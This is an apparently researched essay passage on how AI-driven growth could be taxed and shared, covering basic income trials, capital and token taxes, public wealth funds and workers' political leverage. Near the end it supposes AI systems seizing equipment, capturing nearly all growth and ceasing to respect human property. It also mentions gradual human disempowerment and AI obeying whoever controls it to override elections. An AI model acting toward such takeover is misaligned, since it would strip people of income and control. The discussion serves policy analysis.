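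Open models also limit what foreign suppliers can charge. In Levy Yeyati's economic model, a poor country's loss depends on the price of the AI agent, and a firm that can run a free alternative doesn't have to pay a high price. Microsoft estimated in January 2026 that people in Africa used the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek at two to four times the rate of people elsewhere. But companies choose whether to release their models. If they stopped, or if the best models pulled far ahead of the open ones, poor countries would have to pay the prices the leading companies set.

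Running a model also takes chips and power. A large open model needs expensive servers, so many firms in poor countries would have to rent them from the same few countries that sell AI services. A small model can run on a laptop or phone without an internet connection, and may be good enough to explain fractions or identify a crop disease. The bank's blog post *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* recommends this "small AI" for poorer countries.

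Its press release makes a bolder claim, that AI could let developing countries achieve in a decade what might otherwise take a century. If that refers to income, it implies very fast growth. At 2 percent a year, income per head rises about sevenfold in a century. To rise that much in a decade, it would have to grow by 22 percent a year, more than twice as fast as it did in China's best decades. None of the trade models described here produces growth close to that, though they don't include AI that can do nearly all work.

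The bank's condition is that governments first close the gaps in power, connectivity, skills and institutions. Roughly 670 million people had no electricity in 2023, most of them in sub-Saharan Africa. Only about a quarter of people in low-income countries use the internet, compared with more than nine in ten in high-income countries. The Ghanaian pupils could use their math tutor because their schools had phones, power and a signal.

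## How the gains could be shared, and who would have the power to insist

If machines take over much of people's work, a government could support those who lose their jobs, pay everyone cash, give everyone shares in companies, or push companies to design AI that helps workers. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) analyzes how cash for everyone, shares for everyone and several kinds of tax would affect inequality at three stages of automation. At the tool stage, AI needs a person to use it. At the partial stage, it does some necessary tasks alone and people do the rest. At the full stage, it does every necessary task. A policy that works at the tool stage can fail at the full stage, because it may depend on people having jobs.

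### How much growth would pay for

Faster growth brings a government more tax revenue without any new law. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) estimated in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* how AI could affect American public finances over 30 years. The Congressional Budget Office expects federal debt to rise from 101 to 175 percent of GDP over that time. The table shows how four scenarios would change that forecast.

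| Scenario | Who receives the extra income | Fewer workers, as a share of the labor force | GDP after 30 years, compared with the forecast | Debt after 30 years, as a share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared growth | Everyone, in proportion to income | None | +16% | 136% |
| Unequal growth | The richest fifth | None | +16% | 126% |
| Job losses | The richest fifth | 2% | +16% | 126% |
| Owners take all | Capital owners in the richest fifth | 6% | +35% | 126% |

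When owners take all, AI adds twice as much to productivity growth as in the other scenarios, but the debt is no lower than with unequal growth, because the United States taxes capital lightly. Dynan and colleagues assume that the government would collect about $15 of each extra $100 that goes to capital owners. If the richest fifth received the money as a mix of pay and profits, the government would collect about $26, and debt would fall to about 81 percent of GDP.

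Much of the debt relief also depends on the government sharing less of the gains. With shared growth, debt is 39 points lower than forecast, and 30 of those points come from federal spending that grows more slowly than the economy. Social Security payments to people who have already retired rise with prices, for example, so retirees would fall further behind workers. In the past, Congress has usually let most other spending grow with GDP, and if it did so again, much of the relief would disappear.

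### Support for people who lose their jobs

American unemployment insurance pays about half of a laid-off worker's former wage, up to a limit, usually for 26 weeks. Employers fund it through a payroll tax. It would cover people who lost jobs to AI without anyone having to prove the cause. But someone whose whole occupation is disappearing may need more than six months to find other work, and the payments stop if that person takes a worse job.

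Wage insurance replaces part of the pay that workers lose when they have to take a lower-paid job. If an office worker who earned $48,000 can find only a job that pays $40,000, a program that covered half the difference for two years would pay $4,000 a year. Trade Adjustment Assistance, the lapsed program for workers who lost jobs to imports, offered something similar to people aged 50 and over. Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive (2024) found that eligible workers were more likely to find jobs and earned more in the short run.

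Such help would be hard to limit to workers who lost their jobs to AI, since a company that cuts ten jobs may have bought new software and lost customers in the same year. Dynan and colleagues think the government might have to cover all laid-off workers, which would cost taxpayers more. Two people doing the same job for the same pay could also receive different amounts, because one of them used to earn more.

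Retraining has a mixed record. As a share of GDP, the United States spends less than a fifth as much on training and job-search help as the average rich country. The best results come from programs that screen applicants and prepare them for jobs that local employers are trying to fill. Lawrence Katz and colleagues (2022) found that these programs raise earnings substantially for years. But Hyman found that the earnings gains from Trade Adjustment Assistance faded over ten years, perhaps because technology kept changing the jobs that people had trained for. AI could make such gains fade sooner.

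This help depends on there being other jobs to move into. If there aren't, the government could hire people itself, as the Works Progress Administration did in the 1930s, employing about 3 million people at its peak. Dynan and colleagues suggest care for children and old people, which needs little equipment and many families can't afford. They cite a 2025 survey of 12,000 Americans about a world with very few human jobs. Of the respondents, 39 percent preferred a guaranteed public job and 31 percent preferred a monthly payment to everyone.

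### Steering AI toward helping workers

Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson (2026) want governments to influence the technology itself. They distinguish tools that replace a skill from tools that create a need for new ones. A robot that installs electrical cable would make an electrician's training less valuable, while fiber-optic networks made it more valuable because somebody had to learn to install them. AI can also help electricians do harder work. For example, Schneider Electric, an electrical equipment company, has an AI assistant that suggests likely faults and repairs to its technicians and engineers.

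Companies may not buy useful tools like these, because owners can gain from replacing well-paid workers even if the company produces less. Suppose a company produces 100 and its skilled workers can insist on 60 of it. With a machine that makes those workers easy to replace, the company produces only 95 but pays them 40, so the owners' income rises from 40 to 55. The owners' gain of 15 comes entirely from the workers, who lose 20.

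American governments pay for nearly half of health care and most schooling, so they could ask for software that lets nurses and teachers do more. They could also tax labor and machines more equally. Payroll taxes come to roughly 15 percent of most wages, while the Congressional Budget Office puts the tax rate on the return from new equipment at about 6 percent. But cutting payroll taxes would leave a gap in Social Security funding that taxpayers would have to fill.

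Critics doubt that officials can tell in advance which tools will help workers. AEI's *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026) reports a similar argument by the economist Joshua Gans, and adds that millions of business decisions determine what a technology does to jobs. The three economists accept part of this objection. Software that lets a nurse do some of a doctor's work helps nurses but may lower doctors' pay. Steering also protects workers only as long as they can do something that machines can't, so it would do little at the full stage.

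### Basic income and the cash trials

A universal basic income is a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. It would reach people job programs miss, such as a graduate who has never found work. Paying everyone the same amount doesn't change the dollar gap between any two people, so the effect on inequality depends mainly on who funds the payments, as Growiec and colleagues point out.

The main obstacle to a basic income is its cost. Dynan and colleagues calculate that paying each American $15,000 a year would cost over $5 trillion annually, nearly as much as the federal government spends on everything except defense and interest. The government could cut existing benefits to save money, but Hilary Hoynes and Jesse Rothstein (2019) found that a basic income would give a much larger share of support to childless working-age adults, and a smaller share to old people, disabled people and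 the poor.

Economists have also worried that people would stop working, but the trials have mostly found small effects.

- OpenResearch, a nonprofit that OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman helped to fund, gave 1,000 low-income adults in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years. They worked one to two hours a week less than people who received $50 a month. Their mental health improved in the first year, but the improvement had faded by the second.
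- A German trial gave about 120 people €1,200 a month for three years. They kept working about 40 hours a week, as did the people in the comparison group.
- The charity GiveDirectly is paying people in some Kenyan villages about $0.75 a day for 12 years. After two years, recipients hadn't reduced their work overall, though some had left paid jobs to run small businesses.

Alaska has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu (2022) found that the dividend didn't reduce employment but raised the share of people working part-time by 1.8 percentage points.

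These results suggest that modest payments don't lead many people to quit. They are weaker evidence about a national basic income large enough to live on, because none of the recipients had to pay the taxes that would fund one. If AI left too few jobs for everyone, some people's choice to work fewer hours would also matter much less.

A basic income can also lose its value over time. In 2010 Iran replaced cheap energy with a cash payment to most of the population, initially worth about 29 percent of the median household's income. The government didn't raise the payment with prices, so it lost most of its value within a decade. Even a payment that kept up with prices would shrink relative to average income in a fast-growing economy. If income per head grew by 10 percent a year, a payment that started at a fifth of average income would be worth only 3 percent of it after 20 years. Growiec and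 colleagues therefore recommend tying the payment to total income from capital.

### Why a tax on AI use would run dry

The most obvious way to pay for this is to tax AI. A token tax would charge customers each time they used a model, and AI companies would absorb part of the charge by lowering their prices. Growiec and colleagues expect the tax to reduce inequality for a while and then raise less and less revenue, because what limits production changes from one stage to the next.

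In one economic model, output requires both physical equipment, which includes computers and robots, and thinking, which people or AI software can supply. Whichever is scarce earns most of the income. At the tool and partial stages, human thinking stays scarce, so workers keep a large share. At the full stage, people no longer limit production, and neither does AI software, because a company can copy a program onto every computer it owns and better methods let each computer do more. The number of computers and robots then limits output, so their owners receive nearly all the income.

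The table illustrates this with an example formula from Growiec and colleagues. It assumes an economy in which AI already does all the thinking, software and equipment each start with half of all income, and the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5.

| Software | Equipment | Output | Software's share of income | Revenue from a 20% tax on software income, as a share of output | Revenue from a 20% tax on equipment income, as a share of output |
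|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100 | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 2 | 333 | 17% | 3.3% | 17% |
| 100 | 4 | 769 | 4% | 0.8% | 19% |

Revenue from the token tax dries up only if software keeps improving faster than companies can build equipment. Growiec and colleagues also assume that equipment and thinking grow at the same rate in the long run, which would make software's share settle at some level instead of vanishing. A company with a monopoly on the best model could also charge far more than its software contributes to production. So the argument is stronger against relying on a token tax than against having one.

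A token tax is also awkward to set. A charge of $0.10 per million tokens would have raised the price of GPT-4 by 0.3 percent in 2023, but it would double the price of a small OpenAI model that now costs $0.10 per million.

### Taxes that follow the income

A tax on capital income falls on the owners of whatever equipment is scarce, so its revenue grows as automation spreads. Growiec and colleagues find that using this revenue to fund a basic income would reduce inequality at every stage.

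*AI 2040: Plan A* (2026) proposes that governments sell a limited number of permits to build robots and AI computers and pay the proceeds to citizens. Companies would find it hard to evade a charge they had to pay before the machines existed.

A land tax has a different advantage, because owners can't move land abroad or produce less of it. But land and other natural resources earn less than 5 percent of income, so the tax couldn't raise much unless AI made them far more valuable.

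Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood (2026) favor taxing consumption while workers' share of income is falling, because such a tax doesn't discourage investment. Suppose each person pays a fifth of what they spend and receives $10,000 a year. Someone who spends $20,000 gains $6,000, and someone who spends $1 million loses $190,000. But an owner who reinvests nearly everything pays little. Korinek and Lockwood think governments would have to tax capital directly if AI systems used much of the output for purposes other than human consumption.

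### Whether owners would leave or stop investing

The usual objection to capital taxes is that they would reduce investment. Suppose a machine costs $100 and earns $8 a year, and investors want at least 5 percent after tax. A 50 percent tax leaves $4, so nobody buys the machine. But if the owner can deduct the whole cost at once, the deduction immediately saves $50 in tax. The owner has then invested only $50 and keeps $4 a year, which is still 8 percent. The government is in effect a half-owner. American companies can already deduct the cost of most equipment at once, which is one reason the tax rate on the return from equipment is so low. In theory, then, the government could take much more of the exceptional profits without discouraging ordinary investment.

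Slower investment would also harm workers less as automation advanced. At the tool and partial stages, more machines usually raise pay, so workers lose if a tax discourages people from building them. At the full stage, more machines no longer raise pay, and workers gain from more investment only through the payment that the tax funds.

Capital flight is a harder problem. Dynan and colleagues warn that a country that raises capital taxes on its own will collect less and lose more growth than if other countries raised theirs too. More than 130 countries agreed in 2021 on a minimum tax of 15 percent for large multinationals, but the United States later won an exemption for its own companies. Governments can also base the tax on something companies can't move. A company can move its patents to Ireland but not its American customers, so the economist Mark Garman proposes setting each company's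 contribution by its sales in the country.

Rich people can move too, but studies suggest that most don't. Katrine Jakobsen, Henrik Kleven and colleagues (2024) estimated that raising the wealth tax rate in Scandinavia by one percentage point reduces the number of wealthy taxpayers by only about 2 percent in the long run. A government would lose far less revenue from these departures than it gained from the tax. The owners of an AI company might respond more strongly if moving could save them billions.

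### A stake for everyone

Universal basic capital would give everyone an equal stake in income-earning assets. At first, people would receive the same income as they would under a capital tax whose revenue is shared equally. Suppose ten people have a total income of 1,000, all from machines that one of them owns. A 50 percent tax, shared equally, gives the owner 550 and each of the others 50. If the government instead gave everyone an equal share in half of the machines, they would receive the same amounts.

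Growiec and colleagues prefer the shares because, under the tax, the owner would continue to control all the machines and have strong reason to hide income or campaign for a lower rate. Shares also grow with the economy automatically. Dynan and colleagues add that people may see income from shares as earned, and that companies have less reason to avoid paying their own shareholders than to avoid paying tax.

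These arguments assume that people keep their shares. In 1992 Russia gave nearly every citizen a voucher to buy shares in state companies. Many people quickly sold theirs for cash, and managers and a few investors gained control of most of the industry. Growiec and colleagues therefore say that nobody should be able to sell or accumulate the stakes. But shares that people can't sell may feel less like property, and could lose some of the political protection that property has.

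In 1976 Alaskans amended their constitution to put part of the state's oil revenue into a publicly owned permanent fund. Politicians have left the fund largely intact but have cut the annual dividend it pays residents. In 2016 the governor reduced the dividend from about $2,050 to $1,022, and the state's supreme court later ruled that the legislature didn't have to follow the old dividend formula. The 2025 dividend was $1,000.

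Norway built its oil fund by taxing oil companies at up to 78 percent. The fund is worth about $2 trillion, or roughly $350,000 for each Norwegian, and owns about 1.5 percent of the world's listed shares. The government can spend about 3 percent of it each year, or more than $10,000 per person. That money goes to hospitals, pensions and other public services, and the fund sends nothing to individuals. The fund invests only abroad, partly to keep oil money from distorting the economy at home. This also gives Norwegian politicians few chances to use it to favor local firms.

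A government without oil has to get the shares some other way. If it borrows to buy them, taxpayers gain or lose depending on whether the shares return more than the interest on the debt. If it takes them from AI companies, it must decide which companies count. It must also decide whether to vote its shares. Dynan and colleagues note that a fund that began as a passive investor might not stay one.

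### What governments and companies had adopted by late 2026

The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026), which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in June, would require certain AI companies to give half of their shares to a public fund. The bill would also tax shares that these companies issue later, so they couldn't shrink the fund's stake by issuing more. According to the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Bill Summary*, the fund would pay out 5 percent of its value each year, partly in cash to the public.

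Today that would not be much money. Stan (2026), in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*, put OpenAI's value at $850 billion. Five percent of half that value is about $21 billion, or $62 for each American. To pay everyone $15,000 a year, the fund would need about $100 trillion. It would work mainly as insurance, because payments would become large only if AI companies came to dominate the economy. It could still miss the gains if they went to companies that use AI or own the computers. A fund that held shares in all large companies would cover more of these outcomes.

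The bill would give the government votes and board seats as well as income. The American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* argues that this would create perverse incentives in the boardroom, but *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (Wilkins and Tucker, 2026) sees civic benefits in public stakes. *AI wealth fund proposal wins major support as corporate trust collapses* (Tilo, 2026) reports that most Americans support handing over the shares. The bill was still a proposal in late August, and the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) noted that companies might challenge it as unconstitutional.

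President Trump has also spoken in favor of making the public partners in AI companies (Lichtenberg 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). His administration already holds stakes in Intel and IBM, but as of July it had published no details of a plan for AI companies. One idea under discussion was to put AI shares into "Trump Accounts" (eWeek, *Washington Wants a Piece of the AI Boom*). These accounts, which Congress created in 2025, are the closest thing the United States has to universal basic capital. The Treasury puts $1,000 into an index fund for each American child born from 2025 to 2028. At a real return of 5 percent a year, that would grow to about $2,400 by the child's eighteenth birthday.

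Britain launched a £500 million fund in 2026 to invest in British AI start-ups, mainly to depend less on foreign AI. Growiec and colleagues wrote in September that no country had permanently adopted a basic income. The Marshall Islands may be an exception, since in late 2025 it began paying its citizens about $200 every three months from a national trust fund.

OpenAI and Anthropic have published policy ideas that include basic income, tax reform and public wealth funds, according to the Congressional Research Service. Supporting these ideas costs the companies much less than giving up shares would. The nearest thing to a shared stake is the OpenAI Foundation, a charity that held about 26 percent of OpenAI after the company's 2025 restructuring, but its board, rather than the public, decides how to spend the money. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests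 that AI companies may want the government as a shareholder to protect themselves against regulation, Chinese competition and their own trouble making a profit.

### Why owners and rulers shared before

Whether anyone adopts these policies depends on who can demand them. In *Power and Progress* (2023), Acemoglu and Johnson argue that new machines made ordinary people richer only when employers needed more workers and the workers had enough power to claim a share. British wages lagged behind output for decades while most workers couldn't vote and their unions had little legal protection. Wages caught up after factories needed more skilled labor and workers had gained the vote and stronger legal protection for unions.

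Governments have also needed soldiers. Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage found in *Taxing the Rich* (2016) that countries raised taxes on the rich most steeply when they fought wars with mass armies, because it seemed unfair to conscript the poor and spare the rich. The top American income tax rate rose from 15 percent in 1916 to 77 percent in 1918. Britain gave all adult men the vote in 1918, after millions of them had fought without it.

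Being needed doesn't guarantee workers a share of the gains, though, if they can't move or fight back. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europeans in the mid-fourteenth century and made workers scarce. English workers could move or fight back, and their wages rose even though Parliament tried to hold them down. In much of eastern Europe, landlords later responded to the shortage by forbidding peasants to leave the land.

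AI could remove this leverage. If 10,000 truck drivers strike, shops run out of food, but a strike by people whom nobody needs to employ would disrupt nothing. Most federal revenue now comes from taxes on individual incomes and wages, so the government has a financial interest in healthy, educated, employed citizens. That interest would weaken if most revenue came from data centers.

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues extend this argument to culture and government as well as the economy. They argue that these institutions serve people partly because they can't run without human participation. Companies, armies and ministries could each replace people for ordinary reasons, such as cost or speed, until people had no way to influence any of them. They argue that this could happen without any AI system rebelling, and that people might not be able to regain their influence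 later.

Oil states give some idea of how a government behaves when it doesn't need its people's work. Michael Ross argued in *The Oil Curse* (2012) that since about 1980, dictatorships with a lot of oil have been less likely to become democracies. Other researchers dispute how much of this is due to oil. Qatar and Kuwait share their wealth generously with citizens through public jobs, free health care and subsidies. But in Qatar only about one resident in ten is a citizen, and the migrant workers who do most of the labor receive very little of that wealth. Oil money can support people whose work the economy doesn't need, but the rulers decide who receives it.

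### Whether votes could be enough

Retirees are the best counterexample, because they neither work nor fight, yet they receive the largest payments that most rich countries make. In 2005 President George W. Bush tried to move part of Social Security into private accounts and failed, even though his party controlled Congress. In 2024 about 75 percent of Americans aged 65 and over voted, compared with 48 percent of those aged 18 to 24. Peter Lindert's *Growing Public* (2004) traces much of the growth of welfare states to wider voting rights and aging populations, which suggests that people can use their votes to get a share of the economy's output even when they no longer add to it.

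Retirees have political advantages that displaced workers might lack. Most Americans believe people earn Social Security and Medicare by working, and Dynan and colleagues think this belief gives those programs political protection that others don't have. Working people also expect to retire one day. Americans have been much less generous to poor parents without jobs. In 1996, when Congress tightened the rules, 68 of every 100 poor families with children received cash welfare, and by 2020 only 21 did. Americans might see a 25-year-old who had never found a job as more like those parents than like a retiree. This is a practical argument for calling the payment a return on shares that everyone owns.

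Elections also depend on people to carry out their results. A president who loses has to leave partly because officials, police officers and soldiers would refuse orders to keep the president in power. If AI systems did those jobs and obeyed whoever controlled them, winning a majority might not be enough to take office. Every democracy so far has needed its citizens, so the success of pensions can't prove that sharing would survive if that need ended.

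A public wealth fund could strengthen or weaken people's power to insist on a share of the gains. If individuals have a legal right to the income, they gain some independence from both employers and officials. If the government alone controls the fund, the country becomes more like an oil state, because the government no longer needs to tax its people.

Timing also matters because people still have leverage while employers need them. Dynan and colleagues warn that if most gains went to owners, waiting for proof could make some policies impossible, because the owners would have more political influence by then. They suggest starting a small public fund now, or passing a law that would make the government start buying stock automatically if capital's share of income rose above a set level. A small fund would cost little if AI turned out to matter less than people expect. A future Congress could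 still repeal such a law, but its supporters would only have to defend it, which is usually easier than passing a new one.

### If people don't stay in control of AI

Growiec and colleagues' results all depend on people keeping control of AI and on AI acting in people's interests. Otherwise AI systems might come to own equipment, either because companies gave them that authority to stay competitive or because the systems took it. The effect on people's incomes would be like that of foreign ownership, since the profits would go to someone else.

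Suppose human-owned equipment earns 100 a year and grows by 2 percent a year, while AI-owned equipment earns only 10 but grows by 20 percent because the AI systems reinvest nearly everything. After 30 years, people would earn about 180 and the AI systems about 2,400. A tax on human owners could reach only 7 percent of the total. Incomes among people might be fairly equal, but nearly all the growth would have gone to the AI systems. To share it, a government would have to tax those systems, which would work only if they obeyed its laws. Growiec and colleagues conclude that if the systems also stopped respecting human property, people would receive only what the systems allowed them, which could be nothing.
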